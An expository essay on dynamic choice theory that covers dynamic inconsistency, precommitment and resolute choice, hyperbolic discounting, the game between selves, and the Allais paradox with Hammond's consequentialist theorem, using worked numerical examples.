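# Dynamic Consistency, Precommitment and Resolute Choice

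## Plans, later choices and three kinds of planner

Dynamic choice theory deals with decisions that come in sequence, where an early choice fixes which later choices remain open. Its central problem is that a person may pick the plan that looks best and then, though nothing unexpected happens, prefer to do something else partway through. Preferences are dynamically consistent when a plan that looks best at the start still looks best at every later point to which it leads. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, believed that nobody had analysed the failure of this property before. Economists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have since studied what people with inconsistent preferences do and what they ought to do. Some people do not see the change coming. Others plan around it, give something up to restrict their later options, or hold that a person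 can simply resolve to carry on with the original plan.

### The potential addict

Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells an example that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1976. A person is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Their first choice is to take it while it is harmless and then stop, their second is never to take it, and their last is to become addicted. But anyone who starts will become addicted and will then prefer to continue.

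A decision tree shows choices and chance events in order, each as a node. The addict's tree has two nodes. At the start node the person either refuses, which leaves nothing more to choose, or starts. Starting leads to the craving node, where the person either stops or goes on. A plan specifies what to choose at every node the person might reach, so there are three plans here: refuse; start and then stop; start and then go on.

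Suppose that at the start the person assigns a utility of 10 to starting and stopping, 6 to refusing and 0 to addiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the usual way to give such numbers meaning, by comparing sure things with gambles. A utility of 6 means that the person would be indifferent between refusing and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. On this approach, the value of any gamble is its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

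The naive planner sees that 10 is the highest number among the three plans and starts. At the craving node the planner's preference has reversed, so they continue and end with 0. Strotz, whose own example was a consumer spreading spending over time, called someone who makes this mistake a "spendthrift".

The sophisticated planner works out what will happen at the craving node before making the opening choice. This method is called backward induction. The planner starts with the last choice in the tree, predicts what the person will choose there, replaces that node with the result, and then steps back and repeats until only the opening choice remains. At the craving node the person will go on, so starting is worth 0. Refusing is worth 6, so the sophisticated planner refuses.

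The resolute planner adopts the plan worth 10, starts, and then stops, although at the craving node this planner would prefer to go on. Edward McClennen, the philosopher who formalized resolute choice, thought a rational person could do this.

Now suppose the person can also give up 2 at the start to make going on impossible. This is precommitment, and the means used, such as a locked cupboard, a contract or a friend with instructions, is a commitment device. The person gives up 2, starts, stops, and ends with 8.

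| Planner | What happens | Utility, by the ranking held at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts, meaning to stop, and goes on | 0 |
| Sophisticated, without a device | Refuses | 6 |
| Sophisticated, with a device costing 2 | Pays, starts and stops | 8 |
| Resolute | Starts and stops | 10 |

The addict's preferences are dynamically inconsistent whichever kind of planner the addict is, but only the naive planner abandons a plan midway. The sophisticated planner adopts "refuse" and refuses, and the resolute planner also does what the adopted plan requires. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) treats every node as the start of a fresh tree and counts only what the person does there, not any plan abandoned along the way. Actual behaviour, including the naive planner's, is then dynamically consistent by construction. This usage is coherent,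 but the naive addict still ends up with 0.

### What binding is worth

The sophisticated planner gets 6 without a precommitment device and 10 minus its price with one, so any price below 4 is worth paying. More generally, a device is worth buying when it costs less than the difference in value between the best plan and the best plan the person would carry out without it. That difference is zero for a resolute planner, who would carry out the best plan anyway.

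For a naive planner the gap is the full 10, but the naive planner expects to stop without help and so would pay nothing for a commitment device. This makes the devices hard to sell to the people with most to gain from them, and the number of buyers an unreliable measure of their value.

Few people are certain how they will behave. Suppose the craving takes hold only sometimes, and the person puts the chance of escaping it at *q*. Starting now then leads to a chance node, which backward induction handles by averaging. The person stops and gets 10 with probability *q* and otherwise gets 0, so starting without a device is worth 10*q*. A device is then worth at most 10 minus the larger of 6 and 10*q*. For *q* up to 0.6, this is 4, as before. At *q* = 0.7, starting without a device is worth 7, so a device is worth at most 3 and is still worth buying at a price of 2. At *q* = 0.9, a device is worth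 at most 1, which is less than its price, so the person should start without it.

Strotz divided precommitment into two kinds: a person can permanently close off later options or arrange a penalty for choosing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an everyday example of the second kind, a workplace scheme that moves part of each month's pay into a retirement fund, charges heavily for early withdrawal and requires a month's notice from anyone who wants to leave the scheme. The saver can still spend the money early, but the penalty makes it no longer worthwhile.

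A penalty has to outweigh the preference the person will have at the time, however strong that preference looks from the start. If, at the craving node, going on seems 5 units better than stopping, any penalty above 5 units is enough. The person then stops and so never incurs the penalty. Binding still has drawbacks, including fees, effort, embarrassment, and what the person loses if there turns out to be a good reason to change course.

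Precommitment can look wasteful even when it requires little sacrifice. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes a person on a coffee break who wants to watch one episode of a television show and then go back to work. After one episode the person prefers to watch another, but after two wishes to have stopped at one. A sophisticated planner foresees this and watches nothing, even though the person prefers one episode to none throughout, including at the moment of temptation. Skipping the first episode is a sort of precommitment that gives up that episode to avoid watching a second, whereas a person able to resist could watch the first and stop there.

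This makes being resolute attractive, more so than in the addict's case, where we don't know whether the addict would still rather have stopped than never started. But it doesn't show that resisting is rational. At the moment of temptation the person prefers two episodes to one, so if rationality means doing what best satisfies one's present preferences, it is rational to watch the second.

### New information and changed preferences

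Someone who starts a course of tablets meaning to finish it, then stops because a blood test shows liver damage, is not being inconsistent. A full plan covers each result the test might show, and a person whose plan is "continue if the test is clear, stop if it is not" carries it out by stopping. Dynamic inconsistency excludes such cases. Strotz's consumer is dynamically inconsistent because he departs from his plan even though his earlier expectations about his future desires and resources turn out to be correct.

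A harder case arises when a planner gets news for which the decision tree had no branch. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, models Homer's story of Odysseus and the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, as a series of growing decision trees. The sailors who died on the island had used a simple tree with two options, to sail close and arrive early or to go round and arrive late. The true tree had a further node after "sail close", where a sailor who had heard the song could go on home or stay and die. Kirke (Circe) told Odysseus about that node, and then about two more options, plugging the crew's ears with wax and having himself tied up with ropes.

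Hammond identifies the tree with the hidden node as his own 1976 example of the potential addict. But the dead sailors and the naive addict were naive in different ways. The sailors didn't know the node existed, and telling them about it would have been enough to save some of them. The naive addict has the right tree and knows the facts about the drug, but needs a better forecast of his own conduct.

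The difference between the two sorts of change affects how much binding is worth, because a crude device blocks both. Suppose there is a chance *r* that the person, after starting, learns of an illness that this drug treats, so that going on would be worth 10 and stopping 0 even by the standards the person held at the start. The device still forces the person to stop. Its expected worth, after deducting 2 for using it, is 10(1 − *r*) − 2, which is no better than refusing once *r* reaches 0.2. A device that gives way to a doctor's certificate avoids this loss, but the addict might find an obliging doctor.

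### Ulysses and the lottery tickets

Strotz put a line from the *Odyssey* at the head of his paper, and Ulysses (the Roman name for Odysseus) has been the stock example ever since. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he can have the crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation, or he can sail free. If he sails free, he will later choose between staying with the Sirens and continuing home with no humiliation. He would most like to sail free and continue home, but he knows that the song will make him want to stay. Using the addict's numbers, getting home without humiliation is worth 10, being tied to the mast 8 and staying on the island 0. Hammond's version adds the long way round, which can be given a value of 6. A naive Ulysses sails free and never gets home, while a sophisticated Ulysses has the crew tie him to the mast.

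His trouble comes from a change of taste. He faces no gamble, since he knows exactly where each path ends. Other people get into a very similar position because of the way they value gambles, even though their tastes never change.

The condition at issue, independence, requires that if someone prefers gamble A to gamble B, and each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third gamble, they still prefer the mixture containing A. Anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies it, because the third gamble adds the same amount to the expected utility of both mixtures.

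Many people violate the independence axiom, and the encyclopedia's figures for the Allais paradox, the best-known violation, can be arranged as a decision tree. Of 100 tickets, numbers 35 to 100 win nothing. A person who holds one of tickets 1 to 34 may choose between a sure $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on every ticket except number 1, which pays nothing. Before the draw, the plan to gamble offers a 33% chance of $2,500 and the plan to play safe offers a 34% chance of $2,400. Most people prefer the plan to gamble. If the person then learns that the ticket is one of the first 34, the choice is between $2,400 for certain and a 97% chance of $2,500, and someone who cares a lot about certainty will take the sure money.

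This person has learned something since making the plan, but the plan already provided for that news. The person's tastes have not changed either, since they could have stated both rankings before the draw and kept to them afterwards. The conflict arises because a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of winning matters more to this person when it removes certainty than when it reduces an already low chance. An expected-utility maximiser cannot face this conflict, because the 66 blank tickets count equally in both plans and drop out of the comparison.

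Ulysses and the ticket holder may therefore need different advice. A ticket holder who sticks to the gamble can say that the whole plan, including the blank tickets, is still preferable. An untied Ulysses who sailed on would be acting against what he then wanted and could not give that justification. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that resolute choice does not apply to Ulysses, and that defenders of resolute choice have mostly had the ticket holder in mind.

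Lotito has no such reservation and describes a resolute addict who simply stops. The difficulty is explaining what it would mean to choose against one's all-things-considered preference. If the addict stops because keeping a resolution matters, then the tree understated the utility of stopping at the craving node. Once the tree is corrected, the resolute planner is an ordinary one who never faced a reversal. If keeping the resolution does not matter to the addict, it is hard to say why the addict stops. A defender of resolve has to explain how a resolution can move the addict to stop without raising the utility of stopping.

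### Kinds of evidence

A theorem can show which principles imply others. Hammond proved in 2022 that a person's choices in every finite tree can be explained as avoiding predictably regrettable consequences only if the underlying preferences satisfy independence, along with some other conditions. Someone who rejects independence may accept the proof but deny that rationality requires such an explanation. Thought experiments like the one about the addict test such premises by holding everything else fixed, but they cannot show how common such addicts are. Experiments can measure that, and *Rationality and dynamic consistency under risk and uncertainty* notes that they often find violations of these principles. A count of violations does not settle whether the people or the principles are at fault. The records of central banks, legislatures and hospitals come closest to the choices that matter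 in practice. They show whether a binding rule held when somebody badly wanted to break it, but what would have happened without the rule usually has to be inferred.

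## Theorems on time: discounting, reversals and the game between selves

In the addict's case, a drug changes what the person wants. Strotz proved that even without such a cause, and without learning anything new, a person can abandon a plan simply because a distant date has come near, unless that person discounts the future at a constant rate.

### Strotz's theorem

Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a set period and faces no uncertainty. Consumption at each moment yields utility, *u*, and each extra unit at that moment adds less than the one before. Looking ahead from date τ, the consumer multiplies the utility of each date *t* by a weight, λ(*t* − τ), and adds up the results. The weight depends only on how far *t* is from the present, and equals 1 for the present itself.

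At date 0 the best plan gives every date the same weighted marginal utility:

λ(*t*) · *u*′(*C*(*t*)) = constant

If one date had a higher value than another, the consumer would gain by moving some water to it. When the consumer looks again at date τ, every remaining date has come closer, so the best plan for the rest of the stock must satisfy

λ(*t* − τ) · *u*′(*C*(*t*)) = constant

The original plan passes both tests only if the ratio of λ(*t*) to λ(*t* − τ) is the same at every remaining date *t*. At *t* = τ that ratio is λ(τ), because λ(0) = 1. So λ(*t*) must equal λ(τ) · λ(*t* − τ) for every date τ at which the consumer might reconsider. For example, the weight on a ten-day delay must equal the weight on three days multiplied by the weight on seven. The only continuous functions with this property have the form λ(*t*) = *k*^*t*. This is exponential discounting, in which each extra day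 of delay removes the same percentage of value.

In Strotz's example, someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 has to give the two years the same relative importance that they will have in 1957 to be consistent. He did not think people do this naturally. He supposed that most people start life overvaluing whatever is close, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

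### A reversal in numbers

Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, describes a hyperbolic curve that has performed well in experiments with people and animals. In its simplest form, a reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* days has a present value of *A*/(1 + *D*).

Suppose a person can have a reward worth 100 on Friday evening or one worth 180 on Saturday evening. On Monday evening the Friday reward is worth 100/5 = 20 and the Saturday reward 180/6 = 30, so the person plans to wait. On Friday evening the Friday reward is worth 100 and the Saturday reward 180/2 = 90, so the person takes the 100. The preference switches six hours before the Friday reward, when both are worth 80.

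An exponential discounter never switches. If each day's delay halves a reward's value, the discounter prefers Friday's reward on both Monday and Friday. If each day's delay cuts the value by only 40%, the discounter prefers Saturday's reward throughout.

Economists often use a simpler formula, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968:

*U*ₜ = *u*ₜ + β(δ*u*ₜ₊₁ + δ²*u*ₜ₊₂ + …)

The factor δ is an exponential discount. The factor β, when it is below 1, lowers the value of everything that is not happening now, which is called present bias. The weights on any two future dates differ only by a power of δ, so the person's ranking of outcomes on those dates stays the same until the earlier date arrives. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February nearly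 everyone would choose the seven hours. If δ is 1 and the disutility of work is proportional to its length, then on 1 April the choice is between 7 and 8β, so anyone with β below 7/8 puts the work off.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Strotz's weights depend on distance from the present and on nothing else, so his consumer applies the same weights every day, merely shifted forward. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated this assumption from two others that writers often run together:

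- **Stationarity** concerns preferences held on one day. Delaying two dated rewards by the same amount does not change which one the person prefers.
- **Time invariance** compares preferences on different days. If today the person prefers a reward in three days to another in five, then next month the person will also prefer the reward that is then three days away.
- **Time consistency** also compares different days, but keeps the calendar dates of the rewards fixed. If today the person prefers the reward on 10 June to the one on 12 June, the person will still prefer it on 9 June.

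Halevy proved that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose that stationarity and time invariance hold, and that on 1 June someone prefers a reward on 10 June to another on 12 June. By time invariance, on 6 June the person prefers the first reward on 15 June to the second on 17 June. By stationarity, moving both rewards five days earlier doesn't change that preference, so on 6 June the person still prefers the 10 June reward, as time consistency requires. The other two proofs use the same steps in a different order.

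A person can therefore violate stationarity and still keep every plan. Strotz mentions the champagne he will drink on his birthday, 26 September. Someone might prefer one glass that day to two the day after, yet prefer two glasses on 4 October to one on 3 October. These preferences depend on the calendar date, but they are the same in July as in September. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency and none in stationarity, which fits this example.

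A survey that asks people on a single day about near and distant rewards tests stationarity. Its results are evidence of inconsistency only if time invariance holds. Halevy gave the same students the choices again weeks later. Of the 61 students in his main experiment who were inconsistent, 25 had given stationary answers the first time.

### Strotz's two remedies

A person who foresees a reversal can precommit. Strotz reports that he took his nine-month academic salary in twelve instalments, although this meant forgoing interest on the money. He thought people do not precommit more often because they do not know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, and will give something up to keep their options open.

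His other remedy, consistent planning, applies the sophisticated planner's method from the addict's tree to a choice at every date. For example, suppose a person has a cake of 12 units to eat over three days, with β = ½, δ = 1 and utility equal to the logarithm of the amount eaten.

On the first day, the naive planner gives the three days weights of 1, ½ and ½. With logarithmic utility, the best split is proportional to the weights, so the planner eats 6 units and plans to eat 3 on each of the other days. On the second day, the weights on the remaining days are 1 and ½, so the planner eats 4 of the 6 units left, leaving 2 for the third day.

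The sophisticated planner knows that the second-day self will eat two thirds of whatever is left. But with logarithmic utility, this bad division lowers the value of the leftover cake by the same amount however much is left, so it gives no reason to leave more or less. The sophisticated planner therefore also eats 6, then 4, then 2.

So foresight does not always make people save more. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, worked out when it does, for utility of the form *c*^(1−θ)/(1−θ). A higher θ means a stronger dislike of uneven consumption, and θ = 1 stands for logarithmic utility. Whatever the discount weights, the sophisticated planner saves at least as large a share as the naive one if θ is 1 or more, and no larger a share if θ is below 1. With θ = ½, the naive planner eats 8 units of the cake on the first day and the sophisticated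 planner about 8.3. Someone who expects tomorrow's self to waste the leftovers can leave more to make up for it or eat more now, and θ determines which response is stronger. The result does not hold in general if the consumer has a risky income or cannot borrow freely.

Strotz's solution to the consistent planner's problem was wrong. He thought the planner would discount exponentially, at a constant rate equal to the rate at which the true weight falls at the present moment, so the rest of the discount curve would not matter. Shefrin recounts how Pollak refuted this in 1968 with an example that used logarithmic utility, where consumption depends on all the remaining weights. The cake example shows roughly the same thing in discrete time. A person with weights 1, ½ and ¼ eats about 6.9 units on the first day and a person with weights 1, ½ and ½ eats 6, although the weight falls by half after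 the first day for both.

The first-day self can precommit to the 6, 3 and 3 units it wants by locking 3 units away until the third day. By its own standards, the lock is worth about a third of a unit of cake. The lock works only if nobody will lend the second-day self cake against the locked portion. In the 1990s the economist David Laibson applied this idea to saving, arguing that a hyperbolic discounter can value a savings plan because the money in it is hard to reach.

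### The game between selves

Consistent planning can be modelled as a game in which each date's self is a player. Each player decides how much to consume that day and passes the rest on. A strategy is a rule that gives the amount to consume for every stock the player might inherit. The strategies form an equilibrium if, whatever stock a player inherits, that player's rule is the best response to the later players' rules, judged by that day's preferences. Economists call this a Strotz–Pollak equilibrium. In the cake example, the three selves' rules are to eat half, two thirds and all of the cake they inherit.

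The equilibrium can be bad for all the selves. All three prefer consuming 5.5, 3.5 and 3 units to the equilibrium path of 6, 4 and 2. The first-day self prefers it because the last day gets more, and the second-day self because it inherits more in total, though it eats less at once. Shefrin proves that under hyperbolic discounting such a path always exists, with less consumption on every day before the last. The selves cannot reach it unaided, because a second-day self who inherited 6.5 units would eat 4.3 of them instead of 3.5.

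There can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose the potential addict were indifferent at the craving node between stopping and going on. The person would start if they expected to stop at that node, and refuse if they expected to go on. Both plans are equilibria, worth 10 and 6 respectively by the opening preferences. Shefrin describes competing rules for such ties, including breaking them by the earliest preferences and having a cautious planner assume the worst.

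Ties cause more trouble when a player can choose any amount. Suppose tomorrow's self will save part of the stock if it receives more than 5 units, will spend everything if it receives less, and is indifferent at exactly 5. Today's self wants tomorrow's self to save, but also wants to leave it as little as possible. If tomorrow's self spends when indifferent, today's self has no best choice, because leaving 5.01 is better than leaving 5.1, 5.001 is better still, and there is no smallest amount above 5. No equilibrium exists with that tie-breaking rule. If tomorrow's self instead saves when indifferent, today's self can leave exactly 5, but an earlier self may then face the same problem.

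In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari published an example that they argued had no equilibrium. Steven Goldman replied in 1980 that it did have one, and proved that continuous utility functions guarantee an equilibrium over a finite number of dates. His proof lets later selves break ties in a way that punishes earlier selves for departing from the expected path. Without that freedom, an equilibrium can again fail to exist. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer proved that when consumption can take any value, the beta-delta model cannot represent a person over more than three periods if that person would, after every history, find some small commitment worth having. For the class of problems that Groneck and colleagues studied, the finite game has exactly one equilibrium. With an endless horizon, an equilibrium in which every self follows the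 same rule may not exist for people who are biased towards the future.

### When foresight hurts

In the addict's tree, foresight raised the result from 0 to 6. O'Donoghue and Rabin constructed two examples, one in which foresight helps and one in which it harms. A cinema shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays, and the viewer has β = ½ and δ = 1.

In one version the viewer must miss one film to write a report. On the first Saturday the naive viewer compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which counts as only 2.5, and puts the report off. The next two comparisons are 5 against 4 and 8 against 6.5, so the viewer puts it off twice more and misses the film worth 13. The sophisticated viewer reasons backward from the end. They would delay on the third Saturday, so delaying on the second means missing the 13, which counts as 6.5 and is worse than missing the 5. On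 the first Saturday they can therefore watch the film, knowing they will write the report a week later.

In the other version the viewer has a coupon for a single film. The naive viewer expects to use it on the last one, which counts as 6.5, and so passes up the 3 and the 5. On the third Saturday 8 is more than 6.5, so the viewer uses the coupon. The sophisticated viewer foresees that choice. On the second Saturday, waiting would lead to the 8, which counts as 4, so they would take the 5. On the first Saturday, waiting would therefore lead to the 5, which counts as 2.5, so they take the 3.

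| Viewer | Value of the film missed | Value of the film seen |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 3 | 13 |
| Naive | 13 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | 5 | 3 |

A sophisticated viewer knows they will choose badly later, which makes waiting less attractive. This helps if they are tempted to delay, but hurts if they are tempted to take a reward too soon. On the first Saturday the viewer takes the 3, although they would rather have the 8 two weeks later, which they value at 4 that day. They foresee that they would not hold out for the 8, and they have no commitment device to make themselves wait.

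O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that a very small bias can cause large losses in this way. Suppose β is 0.9, there are 52 Saturdays, the first film is worth 1 and each film is 10% better than the last. If the viewer has a coupon for only one film, the sophisticated viewer sees the first, because β reduces the value of next week's film to 0.99. The naive viewer waits until the second-to-last week and sees a film worth about 117. If the viewer must instead miss one film, the naive viewer puts it off until the last week and misses the best one, worth 129, while the sophisticated viewer misses the second, worth 1.1.

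Sophisticated people can also do an unpleasant task too early. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The best day is Saturday, but a sophisticated student foresees putting it off from Saturday to Sunday and so writes a worse paper on Friday.

Most people are probably somewhere in between. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention a person who expects to have present bias but underestimates it, which economists now call partial naivety. A second number, β̂, between β and 1, can represent the bias the person expects. With the coupon, the outcome depends on whether the viewer expects to give in on the third Saturday, which requires 8 to be at least 13β̂. A viewer whose true β is ½ therefore behaves like a fully sophisticated one if β̂ is up to about 0.615, and like a fully naive one above that. With the report, a β̂ below about 0.615 again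 leads to the sophisticated outcome, but the naive outcome begins only at 0.625. Between these values, the viewer expects to delay on the second Saturday and write the report on the third, missing the film worth 8. That loss counts as 4 on the first Saturday, so the viewer writes the report at once and misses only the film worth 3.

A partly naive person may also buy a commitment device that is too weak. With β̂ = 0.6, the viewer expects to prefer the film worth 8 to the final one by only 0.2 on the third Saturday, and so thinks a fine of 1 for going early is enough. The true difference is 1.5, so the viewer goes early, pays the fine and ends with 7.

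### Personal rules as bargains

Many people resist temptation without any device, by following a rule such as never drinking on weekdays. O'Donoghue and Rabin credit the psychiatrist George Ainslie in particular with the idea that people can bargain with their later selves. In Ainslie's theory, grouping choices together can lead a hyperbolic discounter to wait for a larger reward. Suppose the choice between 100 on Friday and 180 on Saturday comes up every week. On a single Friday, the immediate 100 beats Saturday's 180, which is discounted to 90. But if the person treats that night's choice as settling three weeks at once, the Friday rewards are worth 100 + 12.5 + 6.7, or about 119, and the Saturday rewards 90 + 20 + 11.25, or about 121. Grouping would make no difference to an exponential discounter, because each later pair of rewards would have the same ratio as the first.

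The person would do better still, by Friday's standards, to take the 100 tonight and start the rule next week, for a total of about 131. Ainslie answers that the person cannot count on doing so, because each choice is a test case for later ones. Someone who breaks the rule tonight has less reason to expect to keep it next week, and next week's self, expecting further lapses, has less to protect by waiting. Ainslie compared this to a room of people who each choose once, in turn, either to take a euro or to give ten cents to everyone in the room, themselves included. Giving pays only if it leads enough of those who choose later to give as well.

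In Ainslie's theory, resisting tonight's cigarette makes sense for a smoker trying to quit only while their future smoking is in doubt. Resisting would seem pointless if they knew for certain that they would smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever they did tonight, and the cigarette would seem harmless if they knew they would never smoke again.

This also makes rules fragile. A special occasion gives the person an excuse not to count tonight. A known final Friday is worse, because there is no later cooperation to protect that evening, and the rule can then unravel from the end as the coupon did. A lapse may also only reveal an existing weakness, in which case keeping the rule tonight would not make the person any stronger. Ainslie can reply that the expectation itself sustains the rule, since next week's self will act on it.

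### Temptation without a change of preference

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explain the same behaviour with a single person whose preferences never change but who dislikes having tempting options available. In *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption* (2002), people rank menus as well as the options on them. Each option has a long-run value, *u*, and a temptation value, *v*. The value of a menu is the highest available *u* + *v* minus the highest available *v*.

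Suppose salad has a *u* of 6 and a *v* of 0, while a burger has a *u* of 2 and a *v* of 3. A menu with only salad is worth 6, and a menu with only a burger is worth 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. With both on the menu, the person chooses the salad, since its *u* + *v* is 6 and the burger's is 5, but the menu is worth only 6 − 3 = 3. The 3 units lost are the cost of self-control. If the burger's *v* rises to 5, the person eats the burger, since its *u* + *v* is now 7, and the menu is worth 7 − 5 = 2. This person would book a table in the morning at a restaurant that serves only salad, but would eat the burger in the evening at a restaurant that serves both. The person ranks the menus the same way at both times.

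The Friday and Saturday rewards fit this pattern. Only a reward that is available now tempts the person, so waiting takes effort on Friday evening, while deciding on Monday to wait takes none.

In Strotz's model an option that the person will not choose does no harm, so someone sure to order the salad would not pay to have the burger taken off the menu. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model they would. However, Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2005 that their kind of preference can reproduce any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory. Observed choices may therefore count against Strotz's model, but they cannot favour it over Gul and Pesendorfer's.

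### What the many selves commit one to

Strotz wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals", and compared them to brothers who take turns running a family estate, each favouring himself. He concluded that it makes no sense to tell a government to respect what the consumer wants, because there is no single consumer.

The mathematics needs only a ranking for each date and the assumption that nobody can make tomorrow's choice today. Sometimes the behaviour can be explained without even that. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated planners make the same choices and a single unchanging utility function explains them all. The cake is one such case, since someone who always weighted the three days in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1 would also eat 6, 4 and 2, and would never revise a plan. Shefrin objects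 to the many-selves game on different grounds, because he thinks it credits people with rapid strategic reasoning that they do not do. He prefers a model in which a far-sighted planner and an impulsive doer conflict within the same person at the same time.

Treating a person as several selves matters most when judging whether that person is better off. If each self is a separate party, a locked savings account helps the self who opens it and harms the later self who wants the money. Gul and Pesendorfer's single agent is better off with the account at every date, because it removes a temptation. O'Donoghue and Rabin keep the changing preferences but judge outcomes from a long-run viewpoint that weights all dates equally. They reject the rule that a change is an improvement only if every self agrees, because one self could then block a change that nearly all the others want. Their standard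 still favors the long-run view over the preferences of the self making the choice. Strotz proposed something similar as a practical matter. He would trust people to bind themselves about a period starting a couple of years ahead, but would worry about commitments that bring immediate pleasure and later harm.

The game also assumes that each self treats an earlier self's plan as somebody else's decision, which matters only through the stock it leaves. Strotz held that it is irrational to keep to a plan that is no longer the best merely because it once was. His theorem does not prove this, since it shows only when the best plan changes. A resolute planner accepts the theorem but denies that a plan loses its authority when the ranking of plans changes. Strotz's brothers have no reason to feel bound by one another's intentions, but a person who decided on Monday to wait remembers this on Friday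 evening and may regard the decision as their own.

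## Theorems on risk: plans under non-expected utility and ambiguity

The ticket holder plans to gamble but then takes the sure $2,400, and neither a change of taste nor an approaching date explains the switch. Several theorems show which principles a person must give up to avoid this kind of reversal.

### The Allais choices in two stages

The French economist Maurice Allais published two choices in 1953. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. People most often take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. The two choices differ only in what both options pay on a shared 89% chance, which is $1 million in the first and nothing in the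 second. That shared part cancels out when expected utilities are compared, so no assignment of utilities fits both answers.

Lotito credits the decision theorist Howard Raiffa with turning these choices into decision trees. In the first tree, the person has an 11% chance of reaching a choice node and an 89% chance of receiving $1 million. At the node, the person chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Planning to take the sure million guarantees $1 million, and planning to gamble gives the same odds and prizes as Allais's gamble. The second tree is the same except that the 89% branch pays nothing.

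The options at the node are therefore the same in both trees, but a typical Allais chooser plans to play safe in one and gamble in the other. Someone who considers only what can still happen will choose the same way in both trees, and so depart from one of the two plans.

Which one fails depends on the person. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule under which people weigh outcomes by their rank as well as their probability. The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each better outcome it adds the step up in utility, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. With three outcomes, from worst to best, the value is

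*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + *p*₃)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂)

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility. Buchak's example of someone who avoids risk is Rhoda, for whom *r*(*p*) = *p*². Suppose that nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. In advance, the safe plan scores 1 and the plan to gamble scores 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so Rhoda plans to play safe. At the node the sure million still scores 1, but the gamble now scores 2 × (10/11)² = 1.653, so she drops the plan and gambles.

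Squaring shrinks the 10% chance of winning $5 million before the draw to 1%, but reduces the 91% chance at the node only to 83%. In the tree whose other branch pays nothing, Rhoda scores the gamble at 0.02 and the safe option at 0.0121 in advance. The ratio is 1.653 to 1, the same as at the node, so she plans to gamble and does so when she gets there.

By Rhoda's standards at the start, a device that made her take the million would be worth up to 0.0099. *Dynamic choice under ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2011) studies a similar tree with an extra opening option, which replaces the choice at the node with a sure $0.9 million. If that sum has a utility of 0.96, this option scores 0.9917 for Rhoda. A sophisticated Rhoda knows that she would otherwise gamble, so she chooses this option and gives up $100,000 on that branch to stop herself.

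### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, asked what a rule for choosing in decision trees must be like if only consequences matter. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published a plain-language summary of the premises, which Hammond endorsed. The rule must always find at least one option acceptable, and it must cover every possible finite tree. Two further premises do most of the work:

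- **Consequentialism:** if two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees branch.
- **Consistency in subtrees:** the rule recommends the same options at a node as it would if the tree began there.

To derive independence, suppose the rule picks A over B. Put that choice behind a chance node, so that the person reaches it with probability *p* and otherwise gets Q. By consistency, the rule still picks A there, so the person gets A with probability *p* and Q otherwise. Then offer the person a single choice at the start between that mixture and the same mixture with B in place of A. The achievable consequences are the same, so by consequentialism the rule must pick the mixture with A.

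Over all finite trees, these premises imply a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence and a limited version of the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for events without given probabilities. Expected utility also requires continuity, which rules out cases where a tiny change in the odds makes an acceptable option unacceptable.

Whether the usual Allais choices violate independence depends on what counts as a consequence. Someone who makes them might say that getting nothing after passing up a sure million is worse than simply getting nothing, and if regret is part of the outcome, the choices are consistent with independence. But the theorem covers every decision tree, including trees in which a person feels that regret although nobody offered them a million. Buchak also argues that if theorists can divide outcomes as finely as they like and assign them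 any utilities, the same choices fit any number of utility functions and any probabilities.

Although the ranking is complete, the theorem also doesn't show that a deliberating person must be able to rank everything. As Grilo notes, someone who finds two options incomparable and picks arbitrarily behaves like someone who finds them equally good, so both count as indifferent in the theorem.

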